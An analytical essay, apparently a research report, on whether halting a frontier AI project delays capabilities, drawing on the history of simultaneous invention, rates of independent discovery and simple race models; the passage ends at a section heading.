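# Does halting a frontier AI project buy time? The evidence from simultaneous invention

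## What would it mean for a halt to buy time?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers, campaigners and company heads think the next systems could be dangerous, and ask whether a company should stop before building one. The usual reply is that if someone else will soon build the same thing anyway, stopping benefits the world very little and leaves the company behind its rivals.

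Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given this reply in writing. An earlier version of its policy on catastrophic risks promised certain safeguards whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise, on the ground that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same fear among American labs and policymakers who expect a slowdown in the US alone to hand the lead to China.

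The argument may well be right, but "soon" could mean six weeks or six years. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, complained that people tend to treat any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, which seems a fair complaint. The argument also assumes that someone else would move just as fast if the first developer stopped, which is doubtful when the first developer is the one everybody watches. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

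A *halt* is a developer's decision to pause or abandon work on a capability. *Withholding* is finishing a model but keeping it from the public, which differs from a halt because the model exists and its makers can use it. A *capability line* is a sequence of work aimed at one ability, such as reasoning at length or finding software flaws. A developer can halt one line while continuing others. The *frontier* is the set of most capable AI systems at a given date. The *delay* is how much later the world first gets a capability because of a halt.

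Nobody can observe a delay directly, because measuring it would require comparing the world that had the halt with one that did not. The evidence has to be indirect, and the oldest kind comes from inventors who independently made the same invention.

### Bell, Gray and the gap

On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received Alexander Graham Bell's patent application for a device that would send speech along a wire. A few hours later it received Elisha Gray's caveat for the same kind of device. A caveat was a notice that protected an inventor's idea while he developed it into a device. Both men proposed the same mechanism, in which the voice moves a wire or needle in a liquid and so changes the electrical resistance of the circuit, making the current carry the pattern of the voice.

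A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) treats the telephone as a classic example. A *singleton* is a discovery or invention that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team made. The *gap* is the time between the first independent discovery or invention and the second. For the telephone, the gap between the patent filings is a few hours.

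This case supports the view that stopping is pointless less clearly than it first seems to, partly because it is unclear which event to date. Neither man had a working instrument on 14 February. Bell first heard speech through his almost four weeks after filing, and commercial telephones appeared in 1877. If we instead date the realisation that a fairly simple device could transmit the voice, Gray had it on 1 January 1875 and Bell by that summer, which puts Gray some months ahead.

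Bell and Gray also did not work fully independently. According to Hounshell, Bell heard of Gray's related work in the spring of 1874 and immediately sped up his own, and by 1875 each man suspected the other of spying. The passage in Bell's application that overlapped with Gray's work, on the liquid transmitter, was an afterthought, and historians still argue over how and when it got there.

The case is useful because one of the two then halted. Gray's attorney told Gray's financial backer that they could still contest Bell's patent by filing an application the next day, but advised against it. The backer wanted Gray to concentrate on sending many telegraph messages down one wire, which was where everyone in the business expected to make money. Gray dropped the telephone, but this did not delay its arrival, because Bell carried on.

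If Bell had been the one to stop, the gap would suggest a delay of hours. But Gray had written in October 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", and he still thought its value limited after watching Bell demonstrate it in June 1876. He might not have built it, so a halt by Bell might have delayed the telephone by much longer. But with no competing application in his way, Gray might have changed his mind. The gap cannot settle this, because it measures only when the second inventor had the invention, not whether he would have gone on with it.

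Singletons can mislead in the opposite direction. Once the first discoverer publishes, others working on the problem have a reason to stop, so a discovery can be recorded as a singleton even if a second team was weeks away from it.

### Following a leader

Rival AI developers rarely work as independently as two inventors who file on the same day. They use each other's products, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. A *lag* is the time a follower takes to match a leader whose work it can see, learn from or copy. Gray saw Bell's telephone at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia. If he had then gone home and built one, the months he took would have been a lag, not a measure of how long he needed on his own.

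*Spillover is* the help that a leader's work gives its rivals, including proof that a thing can be done. A lag may therefore be short because of spillover. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and slows down.

The economist Li Gan has worked this through in a simple model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets a follower advance in two ways. Its own research covers a fixed distance *a* each month. Spillover closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining distance *G* to the leader. When the leader halts, *G* shrinks, spillover shrinks with it, and towards the end the follower has only its own research. The time it needs to draw level is

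T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If a follower was keeping pace before the halt, it needs longer than its lag to reach the halted leader, unless there was no spillover, in which case the two times are equal. The more the follower relied on the leader, the greater the difference. In Gan's main illustration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach a halted leader.

Gan took the twelve-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from a measurement. Working backwards from it, Gan calculated that spillover would have to supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The model shows why a lag can understate the time to catch up, but it is little help in estimating by how much.

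The follower's lag can also overstate the delay. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Catching up only brings the follower to the point where the leader stopped. If the worrying capability lies beyond that point, the delay depends on how fast the follower advances from there compared with how fast the leader would have.

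### Four dates that a halt could move

People who argue about whether a halt buys time often have different events in mind. One is the arrival of the halting developer's own system, which may be delayed by less than the length of the halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. When work resumes, the lab passes the later milestones faster than it would have without the halt, and so recovers part of the lost time. This accumulated computing power is called a *compute overhang*.

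Repeated waits can cause a longer total delay than any single wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated a rule that makes AI companies wait after training each new frontier model before using it in their own research. In their simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays were this small because the companies could keep doing research with the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

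The second event is the first appearance of such a system anywhere, and a halt causes "delay" in the strict sense only if it postpones this event. If the halting developer was never going to be first, and its rivals were not relying on it, the date does not change. If it was going to be first, the date moves to when the runner-up builds such a system.

Wide availability is a third event, and it can come many years after the first appearance. Johann Reis, a German schoolmaster, had built a laboratory device to reproduce music and the voice by 1861, sixteen years before anyone could buy a telephone. Telegraph experts dismissed it as a toy. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but as Grace points out, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

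In AI, different companies can set the two dates. The first developer may sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, and another may later publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios noted that Chinese open-weight models were closing in on the frontier and putting advanced capabilities beyond any one company's control. A halt by the first developer would delay the open-weight release only to the extent that the second developer depended on the first.

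The last event is the harm that people fear, and it has no fixed relation to the other three. Anthropic's worry about the weakest protections concerns this event. A halt could make a capability arrive later and from less careful developers, and the harm might then come sooner. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, if computing power does not grow, a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety only adds months of exposure to the systems that already exist.

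How much time is enough also depends on the harm. *When AI builds itself* reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. Repairing them became the bottleneck. Each week before attackers have an equally good tool gives defenders another week for repairs, so a two-month delay is worth having. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk of superintelligence escaping human control very small (*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, 2026). On that view, a two-month delay would do little to reduce the risk.

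### Who stops

Whether a halt buys time also depends on who keeps working. A single company can decide to halt on its own, at least briefly. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026. But Anthropic expects a longer pause by a single lab to do little beyond changing "who the front-runner is". Its policy makes one exception. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has given up on unconditional promises, but it still thinks a lone halt can have some value if the runner-up is far enough behind.

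If every company in one country halts, the closest remaining competitor is abroad. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it down, mainly through American legislation, alongside talks with China. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that the American lead over China is far shorter than the years he thinks safety requires, so an international agreement is probably unavoidable. They disagree about how much time safety requires at least as much as about how far behind China is.

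If all capable countries halt, no one is openly working to catch up, so the delay lasts as long as the agreement does. The difficulty is then that a country might cheat. Anthropic observes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

People misunderstand each other when one is talking about the last case and another hears the first or second. In Astral Codex Ten's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause with China and an opponent keeps attacking a one-sided one. The supporter insists that "almost nobody" wants a one-sided pause and quotes campaigners who ask for a treaty. That is mostly right, though Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, with negotiations to follow. That sounds like a one-country halt, at least at first.

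### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need ideas, computing power, data and skilled staff to train an AI model, and how quickly a runner-up catches up depends on which of these it is short of. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, first by having the program predict enormous quantities of text and then by having it practise tasks.

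The ideas are the designs and training methods. A few are large, such as the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Anthropic says that ideas of that size come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, the pace of progress depends mainly on how many experiments a lab can run.

That makes *compute* central. This is the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models, and it requires chips, data centres and electricity. As Gan notes, labs need the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and support safety research, so chips in one use are unavailable for the others. The data are text, code and, increasingly, problems with answers that a program can check.

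Skilled staff bring *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people learn by practice or contact and never fully write down. Their share of the work is changing quickly. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, while people still made most of the decisions about what to work on. Compute can now do some of the work that used to require more engineers.

A rival can pick up a missing idea overnight by reading a paper. Getting more chips takes money, factories and power stations. Know-how spreads when people change jobs, and a halt may well prompt some people to move. Others can also rent the halted company's data centres, unless it leaves them idle or uses them for safety work.

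## How often do independent inventors make the same discovery?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions, including the telephone, that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn thought that inventions were more or less inevitable. Floyd Allport's 1924 review, *Social Change*, summarised his thesis as the claim that a culture makes inventions "possible, and in fact inevitable" by supplying inventors with materials and concepts.

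In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist of science Robert Merton (1961) worked from 264 cases between 1600 and 1950. Dean Simonton spent a decade searching by hand to reach 1,434. Merton concluded that singletons, discoveries made only once, are the "residual cases" and that all discoveries are in principle multiples (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his reasons was that Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, similarly argues that independent teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the true singletons often came from accident or error.

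If this is right, a developer that halts falls behind its rivals but changes little else. The lists cannot show that, however. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove only that several people can have the same idea, because they were not drawn from a full survey of ideas. To turn 1,434 multiples into a rate, we would need to know how many discoveries in the same centuries were made only once, and nobody has counted those. For scale, biologists worked out more than 67,000 molecular structures between 1999 and 2017 alone.

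### Rates from whole fields

Measuring how often discoveries are duplicated requires looking at all the work in a field, including work that nobody duplicated. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom came close to this in spring 1966, when he asked 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians whether someone else had ever beaten them to a result. According to Clancy, 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, and so doubles the second figure to about 2.5% per project.

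The two answers are more consistent than they seem. A scientist who runs forty projects, each with a 2.5% chance of losing to a rival, has a 64% chance of losing at least one. The 2.5% estimate may be a little low, because scientists who had already abandoned a project after losing to a rival would have answered about their next one.

Structural biology offers better data. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to upload each finished structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides the structure until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the hidden period to find races. They counted a race whenever a second team had already uploaded its structure at the moment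 when the first team's became public, so that neither could have copied the other's finished work. They found 1,611 races, which involved 3,279 of 67,297 structures, or just under 5%. (An earlier draft, the one that Clancy reviewed, gave 2.9%.)

This count is close to a census, which is rare in the study of science. The archive releases every structure after a year, even if no journal accepts it, so the count includes losing teams that never published. Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27%, and the true figure was 3%. AI companies that say they must continue because their rivals are close might also be overestimating the risk of being beaten, although they can see much more of each other's progress than these biologists can.

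The other estimates are rougher. Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that entered the literature of evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high because it counts an author who used a new word in two papers as two discoverers.

Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets, assuming that such papers contain the same idea. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. These pairs account for far below 1% of the papers, but the method can find a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers with accessible text cite them together. It misses every case in which the losing researcher gave up or went unnoticed. Bikard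 told INSEAD Knowledge that the method is based on how science allocates credit, and that technological inventions work differently.

Patent disputes offer one estimate for inventions. Until 2013, the US gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first, so the patent office sometimes had to rule between rivals. It issued 1,329 of these "interference" decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides that number by about 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%. This is surely far too low as a rate of independent invention, because it leaves out rivals who decide not to contest a patent, as Gray did at first.

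Clancy gets a much higher figure by looking at rejected applications. In a large sample of US patents, examiners later cited about 14% when rejecting a newer application as not novel. Many such rejections concern only part of an application, and Clancy estimates that at most 57% of them defeated the whole application. By that estimate, someone reinvented up to 8% of the patented inventions within about a decade. The true figure could be lower, because some of the later applicants were probably copying, or higher, because other people who would have reinvented something must have searched the records and stopped.

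The figures above all concern ordinary work, but *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) covers major inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions dating from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and searched the history of each for parallel efforts. He counted a description alone if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, and a failed attempt if it was on roughly the right track. By this generous standard, 105 of the inventions (55%) had some parallel effort. For 72 of them (38%), two or more efforts succeeded or nearly did.

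Potter had to make many judgement calls, and the hardest were about whether two efforts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter tried to exclude such cases. Where historians called two efforts independent, he generally accepted this without investigating further.

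### Why the rates differ so much

The estimates run from 0.02% to 55%. Much of the spread comes from what each researcher was willing to call a match.

| Source | What counts as a match | How close in time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clancy, on patent interferences | The patent office ruled between rival claims | Usually overlapping applications | 0.02% |
| Clancy, on Hagstrom's survey | Someone else got the result first | During the project | About 2.5% |
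| Hill and Stein | Two teams finished the same or a very similar structure | Usually months | Just under 5% |
| Clancy, on rejected applications | An earlier patent sank a later application | About a decade | At most 8% |
| Potter, successes or near-successes | Two devices did roughly the same job | No fixed limit | 38% |
| Potter, any parallel effort | A workable description or serious attempt | No fixed limit | 55% |

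The number of matches depends heavily on how far apart in time two discoveries can be and still count. Hill and Stein's data do not count a second protein team as a racer if it was a year behind. Potter, by contrast, treats Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor as a parallel to the one that Bell Labs set out to patent in 1948, though Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built his with the materials of the day. A match 22 years apart is weak evidence about whether a halt would gain two years.

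Potter also defines an invention by what it does, and so treats the steam turbines of Carl Gustaf de Laval (1882) and Charles Parsons (1884) as a multiple, although they were different types. A patent examiner, who compares claims line by line, might well have allowed both.

Potter suspects that importance explains part of the gap between his rate and Clancy's. Major inventions solve problems that many people want solved. Many people had reason to look for stainless steel, for example, and seven men in four countries invented it independently. This explanation is plausible, but a list of famous inventions is a poor test of it, because historians have documented the rivals of inventors like Edison far more thoroughly than those of forgotten inventors.

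### Do important problems attract more teams?

A fair test has to measure a discovery's importance before anyone makes it. Citations counted afterwards are unsuitable because a race may itself draw attention to a result. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on structures that were in a race received about 26 citations over five years and the others about 17, but this difference alone doesn't show whether the races caused the extra citations.

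In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how heavily scientists would cite a protein's structure, and used the prediction to measure the project's potential. They based it on thousands of facts that a biologist would know before starting on the protein, such as which organism it comes from, which gene codes for it and how many papers already discuss it. They kept only the first structure of each kind, because later ones are not discoveries in the same sense. About 7% of the structures they kept were the subject of a race.

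The least promising structures were in races less than 6% of the time, compared with more than 10% for the most promising. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential raised the chance of a race by 3.8 percentage points, an increase of about 60%. In a separate survey experiment, researchers in several fields expected more competition for a hypothetical project when Hill and Stein described it as more promising.

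The effect is real, but a rise from 6% to 10% is still far short of 38%. One reason may be that the proteins do not differ very much in predicted importance. The model predicted that a structure at the 90th percentile of potential would reach only the 63rd percentile for citations. The electric light was more important than that. Crowding can be much greater at the extreme. Clancy reports from an earlier version of this research that the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Importance could therefore explain a good part of Potter's high rate, with the loose time limits and loose matching explaining the rest, but no study has separated these factors.

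Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology have good redundancy, but the details do not. He worries about ideas that turn out to be unexpectedly important, because few people are looking for them and, if one gives up, it may be a long time before someone else tries. Potter replies that his list includes such inventions, for example electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He admits that this is weak evidence unless someone sorts the list by whether people foresaw each invention's importance, which would be very difficult.

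### Which rate fits a frontier AI capability?

A capability such as finding software flaws is more like the inventions Potter studied than like a typical paper or patent, because several well-funded companies can see in advance that it would be valuable, and a rival does not need to reproduce the leader's method. Potter defines inventions by function, which a patent lawyer might find too loose, but that definition is right here because a model that breaks into computers is equally useful to an attacker whichever training method produced it. For a capability that several developers are openly pursuing, Potter's 38% to 55% is a better starting estimate than the 2% to 5% for ordinary science.

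This estimate may be too low. Some of the 118 inventions on Potter's list without a second success probably lack one only because rivals gave up once someone else succeeded. AI developers also have fewer targets to choose from than nineteenth-century inventors did, and they can see which ones produce results.

Other differences point the other way. Anybody with a workshop could try to build a better lamp, while a frontier model takes data centres that few organisations can afford. Potter's multiples can also be decades apart, so even a rate of 100% on his definition would not mean that a second inventor was close behind. The rates in this section cannot show how close the second inventor usually is.

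A capability that depends on a trick nobody else has thought of, or that everyone else considers a dead end, belongs with Clancy's fragile ideas. If its developer halts before showing that it works, the low rates of independent discovery are the better guide. Such capabilities are probably exceptions at the frontier, if Anthropic is right that large new ideas are rare there. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a halted project depended on such a trick, and the developer might not know either.

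### From "multiple" to "inevitable"

The most ambitious recent attempt to revive Merton's thesis is by Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They searched for multiples among more than 40 million journal articles with a score called the disruption index. For a given paper it is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. D is high when later researchers cite the new work but not the earlier work it cites.

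Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high D has mostly displaced one earlier work, the most-cited one in its reference list, as light bulbs displaced candles. They count papers that displace the same work as multiples. Among 12,564 disruptive and heavily cited papers from 1900 to 2020, they found that most groups of multiples were small and a few were very large.

That shape contradicts an older model, which goes back to Merton and Simonton. Suppose that every possible discovery attracts many independent attempts, each with a small chance of success. The number of successful makers, k, then follows a Poisson distribution with some average μ:

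P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

Under this formula, large groups of independent inventors are extremely rare. If μ is 1, exactly two people make the same discovery 18% of the time, and exactly seven do about one time in 14,000. Stainless steel had seven inventors. Li and colleagues found far more large groups than the formula predicts in Merton's list, Simonton's list and a set of 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank.

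We would expect a long tail if μ differs greatly between problems, with many people working on some and almost nobody on others. That would agree with Hill and Stein's finding about importance. We would also expect one if the makers are not independent, because one public advance sends many people after the same thing. Both are probably true of AI. Either way, an average rate of multiples is a poor guide to how many rivals are working on a particular capability, and someone deciding whether to halt would do better to count them.

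Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index can hide what Li and colleagues use it to find. If one of two twin papers cites the other, later papers that cite both appear to be citing a paper along with its older source. In the extreme case, that single citation moves D from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of −1. Kim and colleagues built an alternative measure and looked at the ten landmark papers on which it disagreed most with the index. All ten involved a simultaneous discovery or a breakthrough that its authors had spread over two papers.

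The index can also err in the other direction, since two papers that displace the same predecessor need not have made the same discovery. Li and colleagues reply that a disruptive paper shares a field with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance, but their fields are as broad as molecular biology. They also describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on the double helix as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's. This overstates the independence, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data. The long tail does not depend on the index, because it also appears in the three other collections.

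The bigger problem is that the data don't establish the claim in the title. Li and colleagues infer from the fact that breakthroughs come in multiples that they are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But their citation counts cover only breakthroughs that somebody made, so the data can't show whether others were missed.

The Poisson formula is too simple to be true, but it shows how much this can matter. To produce Potter's 38% of multiples among the inventions that somebody made, μ has to be about 0.9. With that average, nobody makes about 41% of the possible inventions. The real share of missed inventions could be much smaller, since inventors who stop when beaten lower the observed share of multiples. Still, multiples can be common even while many possible inventions fail to appear for a long time.

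Li and colleagues end by conceding that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape "how and when" breakthroughs happen. This may be a small concession for the history of ideas, but it leaves little of the case that a halt can't buy time, because a halt is meant to change when breakthroughs happen.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued against funders who wanted to save money by paying only one team to work on each problem. They could appeal to his own theory, which seemed to imply that the other teams were superfluous. Merton answered that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they cannot say how many people it takes to make success likely within a given time. He warned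 that if funders kept cutting the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

Merton wanted discoveries to arrive sooner, and he warned against reducing the number of researchers working on the same problem. By the same argument, reducing the number of teams working on an AI capability could delay it. Merton also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would together eventually make the same discoveries. If a leading AI developer similarly does the work of several rivals, halting it removes more than one team's worth of effort.

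No one knows how many groups would have to drop out before a discovery was much delayed, either in AI or in the science that Merton studied. Potter reports that inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper in the 45 years before Cyrus McCormick first ran his in America. Any one of those inventors could have given up without delaying the reaper much. But only a few companies can train a frontier AI model, so losing one would remove a much larger share of the field.

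## How does the gap between inventors translate into delay?

According to Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine*, we often find in hindsight that if one scientist had not made a discovery, another would have "within a few months or years". That range is too wide to help a company considering a halt. We need to know how long the gap between inventors usually is, and whether a halt would cause an equally long delay.

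### How long the recorded gaps are

Mathematics is a good field for measuring the gap because a theorem is the same whoever proves it. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, and Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, describe many results that mathematicians reached independently. From their dates and an example from one of Lipton's readers, we can work out the gap for twelve results. The second mathematician reached the result in the same calendar year as the first in six cases, in the next calendar year in three, and two years later in one. The other two gaps are 268 years and about 1,300 years.

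Some gaps are surprisingly short. In autumn 1984, editors received announcements of the same new tool for telling knots apart from four groups within a few days. At the other extreme, Johannes Kepler classified a family of tiling patterns in 1619, and the next person known to have done it was Paul Robin in 1887. Short gaps also occur outside mathematics. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, lists three discoveries in chemistry that each had two or more discoverers within about a month. He also says that Joost Bürgi invented logarithms three years before the men who usually get the credit.

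A dozen cases are weak evidence, and they are not a random sample. Lipton was writing about coincidences, and he would not have counted two proofs twenty years apart as one. The gaps are also less certain than the dates suggest. Takakazu Seki's work on what we now call the Bernoulli numbers was published in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, but both men were already dead, so the one-year gap is between publications rather than discoveries. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved the same theorem about groups in 1979, which counts here as a gap of zero. But most of that theorem was already in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan, and if we count Jordan, the gap is 109 years.

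### A race between equal teams

Even a perfectly measured gap is the right answer to only one version of the question. A simple model of a race shows why.

Suppose that *n* equally good teams work independently on the same capability. Each has a *hazard rate* *h*, which is its chance per year of succeeding, given that it has not yet done so. For now, *h* never changes. The chance that one team is still trying after *t* years is then e^(−ht). The chance that all *n* are still trying is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

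P(nobody has succeeded by time t) = e^(−nht)

This is the same as for a single team with a hazard rate of *nh*, so the average wait for the first success is 1/(*nh*).

If one team, picked at random, drops out before the race starts, the average wait becomes 1/((n−1)h). The delay is the difference:

1/((n−1)h) − 1/(nh) = 1/(n(n−1)h)

Now suppose the team that drops out is the one that would have won. When it would have succeeded, the other *n*−1 teams are still working. Because their hazard rate is constant, the time they have already spent has brought them no closer, and they need another 1/((n−1)h) on average. So the delay is the whole gap between the first team and the second. This is *n* times the average delay from losing a random team, because a random team would have won only one time in *n*, and losing a team that wouldn't have won causes no delay.

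If five teams each have a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, a team alone would need two years on average, but the first success comes after an average of 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. Losing a random team delays that success by 1.2 months, while losing the would-be winner delays it by 6 months. The table keeps the hazard rate at 0.5 and changes the number of teams.

| Teams | Wait for the first success | Delay if a random team drops out | Delay if the would-be winner drops out |
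| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 0.3 months | 2.7 months |

So two people could agree on every fact about a five-way race and still disagree about whether a halt would cause a delay of five weeks or half a year, because one imagines halting an average developer and the other imagines halting the one that was about to succeed. Both figures are averages. When the average gap is six months, there is about a 15% chance that the second team is less than a month behind, and about a 14% chance that it is more than a year behind.

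Each additional team that stops adds more delay than the one before. If *k* random teams drop out, the delay is k/(n(n−k)h). In the five-team race, the delay is 3.2 months if two teams drop out, 7.2 if three do and 19.2 if four do. The fourth dropout adds a year, ten times as much as the first.

### Why the recorded gaps are too short

In the model, the losing teams carry on until they succeed. In practice, most teams stop when they hear that another has succeeded because, as Clancy explains, scientific credit and patents go to whoever is first. Many discoveries made only once may therefore be "forestalled multiples", in the historian Brooke's summary of Merton's view, but we cannot tell whether the second discoverer was a week or a century away.

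Lipton and his colleague Ken Regan built this cut-off into a race model of their own. They let the news of a proof take a time *u* to spread, after which nobody counts a second proof as independent. If the second team would really need an average time *G*, the gaps that make it into the record average only

G − u / (e^(u/G) − 1)

Suppose that news takes a year to spread. If rivals would have needed six months on average, the recorded gaps average about four months. If they would have needed ten years, the recorded gaps still average only about six months, because only the unusually quick rivals are recorded. A twentyfold difference in how long the world would have waited therefore changes the average recorded gap by only about two months. The share of discoveries that become multiples changes much more, from about 86% in the fast case to under 10% in the slow one.

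We therefore learn very little from the fact that nine of the twelve mathematical gaps are about a year or less. We would expect this whether the typical rival was months or decades behind. The two enormous gaps arose because later mathematicians apparently didn't know about the earlier results. Merton pointed out that scientists often publish a discovery that nobody notices until someone makes it again. But these two gaps probably overstate the typical delay, since people tend to overlook results they have no use for. Whitty quotes the mathematician Peter Cameron's guess that Jordan's theorem was forgotten because it had little use until a much larger project in group theory needed it.

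Early news of an invention deters some rivals, though fewer than one might expect. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues of what happened when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months rather than when it granted them. Later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. The effect may be this small because searching patents is hard and many inventors do it poorly.

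Researchers have also looked for the effect in the number of people who make each discovery. Brannigan and Wanner argued in 1983 that the historical lists fit a formula in which each success makes another less likely, because scientists communicate. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton summarises his reply, in which he estimated the effect from his own list, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's. In all three, the effect was tiny and in the opposite direction, with one success making another slightly more likely. A plain Poisson formula, in which successes don't affect each other, fit the lists just as well.

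Publication may still affect rivals. Simonton also ran six computer simulations of discovery, some of which let scientists learn of each other's successes and failures. All six gave the same distribution for the number of people who make a discovery, so these counts cannot show whether scientists knew of each other's work. The simulations did differ in how many possible discoveries nobody makes. Simonton elsewhere put this at more than a third, but historians cannot check the figure.

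Unlike mathematicians, AI companies rarely stop when a rival gets there first. They have customers to keep, and a rival's success may make them work harder. We can therefore see when the second and third companies succeed, but by then they have had the leader's product to study, so the time between successes is a lag rather than an independent gap.

### From a yearly chance to a long wait

Since the recorded gaps provide so little information, it may be better to start from how often scientists beat one another to a result. Clancy does this, using a 2% to 3% risk of being beaten, taken from studies of academic papers. Suppose a scientist abandons a year-long project. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the project takes two years and the same risk is spread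 over both, the chance rises to between 74% and 82%.

For important ideas, Clancy uses an illustrative 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, which lowers the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years to 12%. The median wait is still six or seven years, which is a long time for an idea that is very likely to be rediscovered eventually. At 2.5% a year, the median wait is about 27 years.

The race model applies here too, with all the teams except the halting one combined. In the five-team example, the other four have a combined hazard rate of 2 a year, so there is only a 14% chance that none of them has developed the capability after one year. People who say that a halt is pointless and people who say that lost ideas stay lost for decades can both be doing the arithmetic correctly, but with different rates. For a frontier capability, the rate depends mostly on how many capable teams want it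 and how good they are.

Clancy also assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every year, though he admits that it might rise as scientists fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other things. If the chance starts at 2.5% and grows by a tenth each year, the probability that the idea is still undiscovered after 20 years is about 22%, compared with 60% if the chance stays at 2.5%.

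### Leaders, laggards and stages

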